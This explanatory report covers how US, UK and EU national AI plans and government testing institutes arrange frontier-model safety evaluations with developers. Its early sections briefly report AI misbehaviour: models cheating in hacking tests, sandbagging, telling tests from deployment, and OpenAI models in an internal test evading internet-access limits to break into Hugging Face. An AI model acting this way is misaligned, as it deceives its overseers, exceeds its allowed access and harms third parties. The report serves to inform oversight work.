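# How national AI plans organise government and industry cooperation on AI safety testing

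## Why governments need developers' help to test AI models

A national AI plan is a government's published programme for artificial intelligence, which may be called a strategy, action plan or basic plan. It directs ministries but does not by itself bind companies. Governments use these plans to promise economic growth, and many also promise tests to find out whether powerful AI models are dangerous. They cannot run those tests well alone because private companies hold the models, the computers that run them and most of the records of how they behave. Governments also have secrets and legal powers that the companies lack. Since 2023, governments and companies have worked out several ways of testing together, some voluntary and others based on law.

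The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The companies that build these models, called developers, add safeguards such as refusal training and filters to stop them from helping with harmful tasks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, uses a slightly wider definition that includes a model's potential impacts.

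### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Testers who want to know whether a model could help somebody break into computers can run a capability test, which measures whether the model can find and exploit software flaws. One common format is capture-the-flag, in which the tester hides a string of letters and numbers inside a simulated computer system and the model has to exploit its weaknesses to reach the string. Scoring is easy to automate, since the model either produces the string or does not. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates models, has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and has made its tests harder as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, the news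 site The Decoder reported. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

Behaviour is what a model does with its abilities. A model that is very good at hacking may or may not stay within the limits of its task. In the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model studied sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking exercise.

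The strength of a model's safeguards is how much effort a determined user needs to get help the model is meant to refuse. Testers measure it by rephrasing requests and trying different tricks until the model complies, and they record how long that takes. The time rose from minutes to hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

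Confusing a model's capabilities, tendencies and refusals leads to wrong conclusions. If a model fails to write a working attack, it may lack the skill, or its refusal training may have stopped it. It may also have the skill but perform below it, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring tendencies, faults many existing tests for mixing up tendency with capability or with refusals. It treats capability and tendency as different kinds of quantity, since more capability always improves the odds of success, whereas a tendency may help with a task only within a certain range.

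Even an evaluation that finds no problems does not prove that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark scores predict real-world behaviour poorly, and testers cannot foresee every use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real deployment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, reports accuracy as high as 80 per cent. An evaluation therefore gives a government evidence about risk, and the quality of that evidence depends heavily on what the developer lets the tester see.

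### What only the developer can supply

Bengio and colleagues describe the government's basic difficulty as an information asymmetry, meaning that developers know things the government needs for its decisions. These include what data the model was trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on the company's own tests. Developers keep much of this private, partly for sound commercial and security reasons.

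A government could try to do without developers' help by training comparable models itself. That costs hundreds of millions of dollars per model, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A government could instead wait for a model's release and test the public version, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works badly. The public version's safeguards hide the full extent of what the model can do, and caps on the number of queries can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. Any dangerous capability they find is also already available to the public. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception because a government can run and alter them on its own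 machines. However, the download may not include the training data or the developer's internal test results.

Testers therefore need access to models before release. They may also need access to models that developers don't plan to release, since leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials who examined only public products could not see that risk.

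Access to versions without safeguards is just as important. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also asks to be able to switch filters off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material the tester chooses. If a helpful-only model fails the hacking exercise, it is much less likely that the model refused and more likely that it lacked the skill.

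How deep the access goes determines what a tester can find. In their study of external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

| Access | What the tester can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Finds obvious dangers and weak safeguards, but results depend on which prompts the tester happens to try |
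| Grey-box | See some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next piece of text, and fine-tune the model | Gives better estimates of how well the model can perform and draws out hidden abilities |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal states | Can expose dangerous abilities that questioning misses entirely |

Most outside testers work near the top of that table. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which testing only a model's outputs missed risks, and adds that deeper access may raise security concerns for developers.

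Internal records help testers to interpret what they find. An outside tester can calibrate new results against the company's own, and use details of its safeguards to decide where to probe. Missing records limit what testers can study. When the UK AI Security Institute analysed how models reasoned about cheating, it left out two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Other evidence is hard to study away from company premises. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that even there the investigators could not query the model involved or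 directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Private organisations made both visits, which depended on the company's consent.

Governments also depend on developers for computing power. Testers who reach a model through the developer's interface run every query on the developer's machines, and a long series of agent tests needs a great many queries. Testing time is also short. The AI Security Institute estimates that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The deepest work takes several weeks and can include expert attackers and trials of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. According to Charnock and colleagues, the institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.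 To cope with short deadlines, the institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments before the model arrives.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and a version without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. Evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another, supervising them takes staff time, and long tests can delay a launch. The access study argues that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can probably contain these risks, and UK AISI already uses code names for companies and restricts sensitive material to named staff. The institute also wants guarantees that developers will not log its test questions, because a model trained on them would score differently without being safer.

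### What only a government can supply

Developers know their models, but they know far less than intelligence agencies do about the people who might misuse them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, observes that AI companies have only limited access to classified threat intelligence, even though they face sophisticated state attackers. This affects test design from the start, because a useful hacking evaluation begins with a plausible path to harm: who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model would remove. The AI Security Institute found that working this out in detail often requires highly sensitive information. The institute can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, which it works with, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States,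 the National Security Agency has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

A company that holds back a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Government testers don't face that pressure because they have no model to sell. They can also put unreleased models from competing companies through the same exercises, which no single developer can do. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that UK AISI's tests since 2023 let it compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems at a time when governments wanted independent verification.

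Governments, like non-profit evaluators, do not depend on AI sales, but that does not make them disinterested. A ministry whose national plan promises growth has reasons to keep developers content. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, explains that institutes need close relations with companies to get access, but that this closeness risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Close relations can also reduce the willingness to enforce rules.

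Governments can have legal authority that no private tester can match. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that American law provides for on-site inspection in both nuclear power and banking. AI testing institutes usually have no such right and depend on consent, which left UK AISI's access vulnerable in autumn 2026. In September, Kelly (2026) described reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new systems. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the British before release. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

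Britain had been considering a Frontier AI Bill that would make evaluation mandatory, but as of early 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. A British statute might not have settled the matter anyway, because both the developers and the government pressuring them were American. By a count Bengio and colleagues cite, the United States produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2 per cent, so most governments that want to test a frontier model before release also have to ask a foreign company for access.

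### From 2023 to 2025

Cooperation began in July 2023, when leading American developers promised the White House that they would put their models through internal and external testing before release. That November, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit, and Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own institutes in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) agreed to test jointly with its American counterpart and announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in its *Fourth progress report*. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers made further safety commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a role in defining dangerous levels of capability.

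In 2025 the British and American governments shifted their emphasis towards growth and national security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, its American counterpart dropped "Safety" from its name in June, and the White House published an action plan in July centred on winning a technological race. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the British change, arguing that it removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to contest its work. The British government also made an economic case for testing. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes AI as central to the country's growth plan and presents work on security risks as a way to build public trust and ensure safe adoption. Testing continued under the new names. The British institute studied more than 30 frontier systems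 in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks during 2025.

### Forms of cooperation

Governments and developers now work together in six main ways, listed here from the least binding to the most.

- Shared standards and test methods give both sides a common way to run and report evaluations, and companies are free to ignore them unless a contract or law says otherwise.
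- Testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate models and develop test methods, usually without power to block a release.
- A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own safety practice, with no legal penalty for breaking it.
- Under an access agreement, a developer and an institute negotiate in writing how the institute may examine models, often before release.
- In a release review, officials examine a model ahead of its launch, and a scheme that is voluntary on paper, such as the framework for testing hacking ability whose completion Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August, can come to work like a licence.
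- Legal codes rest on a duty in law and leave industry to help write the detailed rules, as under the European Union's AI Act, for which BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

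## What national AI plans say about testing

Between January and July 2025, the British government, the European Commission and the White House each published an AI plan. All three are mostly about growth, computing power and the wider use of AI, with a few paragraphs on testing. Whether those paragraphs lead to a test of a frontier model depends on whether they state an aim, assign a task to a named body, commit money or propose a law.

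### Aims, tasks, money and law

One recommendation in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) combines an aim, a task for a named body, funding and regulation. Matt Clifford, whom the technology secretary commissioned to write the plan, wanted the country's testing institute to remain a world leader and expand its research on model evaluations. He also called for continued investment and for quick clarity on how the government would regulate frontier models. Ministers responded the same day, 13 January 2025, in a document also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed, promised to settle the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews, and announced a consultation on a law covering the most powerful models.

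An aim in a national plan commits nobody to a particular action. A task assigned to a named body is stronger, because a minister or a parliamentary committee can ask that body whether it has done the work. But the task binds only officials, so if a government tells its institute to test a model, the company that owns the model can still refuse. Funding pays for testers and computers but does not require companies to give them access. A law can require a company to cooperate and punish it for refusing, but a proposed law has no such effect until a legislature passes it.

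*White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, described the American plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals when it came out. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put the plan's section on testing frontier models first among its strengths, but warned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

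Governments can push companies to meet requirements by making them conditions of government contracts, though a company can still turn the contract down. The White House wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Clifford suggested that British government contracts should set standards and best practice, including performance evaluations. Neither plan makes testing for dangerous capabilities a condition of selling to the government.

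### The American plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. McDermott Will & Schulte noted that it followed President Trump's existing aims, including deregulation. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins from the premise that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". It discusses evaluation mainly in two places and gives different reasons for testing in each.

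The passage headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" belongs to the part of the plan about innovation. Its authors treat evaluations mainly as a way to measure how well AI performs and how reliable it is, especially in regulated industries. They recommend five actions:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. CAISI is the American testing institute.
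- NIST and other science agencies should support research on how to measure AI.
- CAISI should bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned.
- The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation should pay for testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings.
- The Department of Commerce should convene an existing NIST consortium to develop common measurement techniques.

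None of the five names frontier developers as partners. The passage does call for regulators to explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This could give evaluations legal force without a new AI law, because a regulator that already has power over a product could ask for test results under that power. The approach would suit AI in medicine or banking better than a general-purpose model that no sector regulator oversees.

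In the other passage, which comes under diplomacy and security, the White House warned that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also argued on strategic grounds for testing American models in particular. Because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its own models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing domestic models also provides intelligence about foreign ones.

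The US plan therefore gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that understand weapons and hacking. CAISI is also to examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and to compare American and foreign capabilities. Federal agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers. CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions are to keep a set of national security evaluations up to date.

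The phrase about partnership doesn't specify whether CAISI sees a model before release, how much access it gets, how long it has for testing, or what happens if the testers find something dangerous. In a passage on open-weight models, the plan states that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Under the plan alone, then, a company told of a worrying result would decide what to do about it.

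In all, 17 of the plan's recommended actions name CAISI. One appears twice in identical words, so there are 16 separate tasks.

| Kind of task given to CAISI | Actions | Industry partner named |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models or building evaluations | 6, including the repeat | Frontier AI developers, in one action |
| Helping agencies and researchers to evaluate | 2 | None |
| Research on how models work and how to control them | 1 | None |
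| Security, assurance standards and incident response | 6 | Leading American AI developers in one action, wider industry in two |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | 1 | None |
| Recruiting researchers | 1 | None |

Four of the 17 name industry as a partner, and two of those name AI developers. One covers the evaluation of frontier systems. The other covers protecting the developers' own technology from hackers and disloyal employees, which gives them their own reason to work with CAISI. Of the remaining two, one deals with standards for high-security data centres and the other with teams that respond to AI incidents.

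CAISI can do some of its evaluation work without developers' consent. For example, it is to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which lets CAISI test those models without asking. The only task that depends on American companies giving it access to unreleased models is the one most directly relevant to new dangers.

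The plan specifies no funding for any of CAISI's tasks and no timetable apart from the twice-yearly meetings. White House officials expected agencies to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on ideological neutrality in government AI, data centres and AI exports. None dealt with testing frontier models for danger, and an order on that subject did not follow until June 2026.

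America's AI Action Plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and verify their customers. It also calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposes no equivalent requirement for AI developers, although it names biological weapons among the risks of frontier models. One practical reason may be that laboratories depend on federal grants, which the government can withhold, while the largest AI companies raise most of their money elsewhere.

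### The British plan

Clifford's 50 recommendations are also mainly about growth. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier, and to become the best state partner for those building frontier AI. He counted the testing institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, among the country's existing strengths. It was the first such institute to evaluate frontier models before their release, and he described its success as a growing source of international influence.

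Clifford was cautious about the law he asked for, writing that any regulation of frontier models should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up. Developers had given the institute access voluntarily, and they might share less with a body that could use what it learned against them. But a company can also end voluntary access whenever it likes. Clifford did not say how a law should balance these risks.

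In their response to the plan, UK ministers went further than the plan itself, saying they intended to make the institute a statutory body, which is established by an act of Parliament and which a later minister cannot simply close. In a statement to Parliament about the plan, they repeated their intention to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. They said the law would also help business by ending regulatory uncertainty. The institute's statutory footing and the requirements on developers are separate, so Parliament could establish the institute in law without giving it any right to access a model.

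Clifford made two other recommendations that affect testing. He wanted the government to recruit a small number of elite AI specialists, some of them for the institute, using a headhunting team as good as those of top AI firms. He also wanted it to invest in assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. This would extend testing beyond frontier models to the ordinary AI products that a hospital or bank might buy.

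### A plan that praises safety and assigns nobody to test

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (9 April 2025) is harder to classify. It describes trustworthy AI as pivotal for economic growth and the safety of European AI as a selling point. It also calls for Europeans to build frontier models. It proposes raising €20 billion for AI infrastructure, notably up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, where developers could train models that come closer to matching human abilities. Yet the plan does not appear to give anyone the task of testing such models for danger.

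The three plans also describe testing that helps companies bring products to market. The Commission refers to Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products, and to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a system under a regulator's supervision. The American and British plans also include sandboxes. These schemes may well catch faults, but a company testing its medical software in a sandbox is doing quite different work from an institute checking whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Counting every mention of "testing" would therefore greatly overstate how much safety testing the plans contain.

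The chapter on regulation gives the Commission's AI Office, which helps to apply the EU's AI Act, a role in advising and supporting industry. The office is to run a free service desk, aimed especially at smaller companies, that answers businesses' questions about the act. Companies can also join the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing to comply.

Of the four categories, the European plan has an aim and a great deal of money, but it does not appear to include a frontier testing task or propose a law on such testing. Calling it the weakest of the three plans for this reason would be misleading, because the EU had already passed its law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, eight months before the plan. CADE's *Commission sets out AI Continent Action Plan to scale Europe's AI capacity* describes the strategy as carrying out existing rules instead of adding new ones. The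 Commission mentions the code of practice for general-purpose models only briefly, among the instruments that help companies comply.

The legal category has to cover laws already in force as well as those a plan proposes, because a government that already has a testing law can leave testing out of its plan. If a country had no such law and its plan also omitted testing, the government would have only developers' own promises and whatever access they chose to grant.

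| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 July 2025 | 13 January 2025 | 9 April 2025 |
| Main goal | Have the world's most powerful AI and lead in using it | Growth, better public services and British companies at the frontier | Become a global leader in building and using AI |
| Body named for frontier testing | CAISI, with security and other expert agencies | AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | None apparent; the AI Office runs a help desk |
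| Role of industry | Partner in evaluations, security and incident response | Voluntary collaborator whose trust the institute should keep | Investor, builder and user of AI, with help to comply |
| Money for frontier testing | No sum given | No sum in the plan; £240 million for the institute later in 2025 | No sum apparent |
| Duty on developers to submit models | None | None; ministers promised to consult on a law | None added; the AI Act applies separately |

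### What the progress reviews report

The British government has published the fullest account of what it did. Its one-year review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported in January that it had met 38 of its 50 commitments. The testing institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. That is a large sum for such a body, but less than the £500 million ministers set aside to back British AI companies or the £2 billion for public computing power.

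Recruitment also went well. The government set up its headhunting team, and the institute grew to more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The review also counts the 30 frontier models the institute had tested by then, some before the plan existed. Work on assurance moved more slowly. The government created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but did not plan to open it to applicants until spring 2026, more than a year after the plan.

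The government made less progress on regulation, where it had met only half of the plan's recommendations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) lists the steps ministers could cite: funding for assurance, a consultation on a new sandbox, and more money for regulators to improve their AI skills. The review does not mention the promised law on the most powerful models or a statutory footing for the institute. A score such as 38 out of 50 can hide this gap, because Clifford had recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" the institute, which ministers can do with money alone.

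In the United States, the closest thing to a review is the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing that January. The paper lists several results in science funding. For example, the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories and had joined the chipmaker Nvidia in a project worth about $150 million to build open models for research. On testing, the paper describes CAISI's duties but does not report how many models CAISI had evaluated or what it had found.

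The committee described CAISI as a body that tests the most advanced American and foreign models, and the briefing paper, which is not an audit, does not show that CAISI had been idle. The paper does show how far the arrangement rested on executive decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had restructured the institute in June 2025 and set its duties himself, including negotiating voluntary agreements with companies. The committee had passed a bill in 2024 that would have authorised a similar centre in law.

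The European Commission marked its plan's first year with a list of milestones that included 19 AI factories (supercomputing centres with support for AI developers), 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, and €1 billion earmarked to support the use of AI. The list has no item on testing frontier models, which the plan had not set as a task. The Commission did deliver the help desk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

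The British government left its promise of a law unfulfilled through most of 2026. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) points out that the King's Speech in May, which set out the government's bills for the coming session of Parliament, included none on AI. Ministers changed their tone in the autumn. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

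Within days, the government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill already before Parliament. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it, Britain will have moved from a task and a budget to a legal power, though not by the route ministers described in January 2025.

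Members of Parliament were not satisfied with the position in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but notes that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The ten gaps it listed in the British system include the lack of statutory powers of access and of any power to halt a release.

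## Government testing institutes

Most government testing institutes are not regulators. British MPs have complained about this in the case of UK AISI. If an institute's staff find that a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot order the developer to fix it, fine the company or keep the model off the market.

An AI testing institute does the equivalent of a car crash test, but it may keep the results private and, unlike a regulator, cannot force a company to meet a standard. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

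A standards body writes methods for a whole industry and seldom judges a particular product. A private evaluator such as METR examines particular models, but it has no right to classified information and does not represent a government. These roles overlap. The American institute belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and spends much of its time on guidelines. The European Union's AI Office can enforce a law, which makes it closer to a regulator.

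### Homes, budgets and powers

The table compares eight national institutes. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Country | Where the institute sits | What it rests on | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Executive decision | $10 million a year |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Executive decision; ministers promised a statute | £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review |
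| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries | Executive decision | No separate figure |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | AI Basic Act | No separate figure |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | No separate figure |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for the centre |
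| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | A$29.9 million |

South Korea is the clearest exception in the third column because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. Closing the institute permanently would therefore probably require a change in the law. Elsewhere, a minister or cabinet could set up the institute without a vote in parliament, and a successor can merge, rename or close it in the same way. An institute without a founding statute also has no statutory duty to publish its findings. All eight institutes generally need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

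The American budget is small for the country where most frontier developers are based. AP put it at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that UK AISI spends roughly $80 million a year. Training a single frontier model costs several times that. The US government spends more on testing than the American budget shows, because the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies do part of the work with their own money.

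### The American institute under three names

The Commerce Department created the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). During its first full year, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and carried out two joint tests with its British counterpart before the models' release. NIST's public list of the institute's work includes both tests.

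Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers at the time expected a shift from safety to acceleration.

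Supporters of continued testing reacted fairly calmly to the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie took the survival of the core mission under a new name as a sign of bipartisan support. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing. It also urged the administration to work with Congress on resources, when proposed budget cuts and staff departures had raised doubts about NIST's capacity, CIO Dive reported.

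Lutnick also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon goes to CAISI, which coordinates with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Otherwise, the developer might have to approach each department separately. The designation gives CAISI no power over the developer. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* says leading companies work with the institute "on a voluntary basis" for help in evaluating their most capable models before deployment.

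Under NIST's current mission statement, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute leads only unclassified evaluations of national security risks and is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty would conflict with its testing role if its results on an American model gave a foreign regulator grounds to act.

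In December 2025 CAISI was advertising for engineers, biologists and hacking experts to work in San Francisco and Washington. It described itself as a startup within government. It has since signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI, and another with OpenMined, a non-profit. According to MeriTalk, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That month it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies it has testing agreements with.

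Its leadership was much less steady. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and reportedly pushed Burns out after four days. AP called this a firing, while Mitchell described a change of plan and corrected an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his existing job, and AP found in November that the institute still had no permanent leader.

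CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, attributed the change to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about the public backlash against AI and data centres. The new term does not indicate how capable a tested model is. The first duties in the centre's current mission statement closely match those that SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, listed after the 2025 renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI".

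Loss of control has become a more prominent subject, even though the administration dropped the word "safety". Researchers use the term for cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's controls. This was a central worry of the safety institutes founded in 2023. In October 2026 the US institute joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises these companies on how to detect loss of control, shut it down and report it to the government.

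### The British institute

The British government launched a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million. That November, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and kept it inside the science and technology department. Its staff are therefore civil servants, and the technology secretary answers for it in Parliament.

With its larger budget and more than 100 technical staff, the institute can run a research laboratory as well as a testing service. Some of its teams study dangers, including hacking, chemical and biological misuse, crime, models that act outside human control, and AI's influence on what people believe and do. Others study safeguards, ways to limit the damage from a model its operators cannot trust, and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations,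 so outside researchers can use the same tools.

The UK AI Security Institute also funds research elsewhere. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with more than £15 million and whose backers included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Such partnerships supplement public money and provide computing power that universities lack. They also mean that the institute tests the models of a company that is a partner in one of its programmes.

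Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "safety" to "security" at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

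The change removed some harms from the institute's scope and added others. People who suspect that an automated hiring system treats them unfairly can expect little help from the institute, while police forces facing AI-assisted fraud can expect more. The institute also continued its research into models that misbehave on their own, for example in a later study of cheating in hacking tests. The new name therefore describes its work poorly, since that study would fit just as well under "safety".

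### Institutes in six other countries

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, with several other ministries taking part. Its early work included guides to evaluation and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japanese companies can use the guides to test their own products, so testing can spread without the institute examining each model.

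South Korea opened its institute that November at a state research laboratory. It formed a consortium with 24 companies, universities and research organisations, which gave industry a formal role in the institute's work from the start. Because South Korea has its own AI developers, the institute has local partners that most countries lack.

In May 2024, Singapore designated Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which already had S$50 million in public funding, as its AI safety institute. A university centre can recruit researchers and publish their work more easily than a ministry can, but it has less access to intelligence agencies and classified information.

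In November 2024, Canada divided its institute's research between CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, and the National Research Council, which works on the government's priorities. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a small centre that coordinates projects at universities and other partners. Indian officials wanted tools suited to the country's own languages and social conditions, which tests written for English speakers can easily miss.

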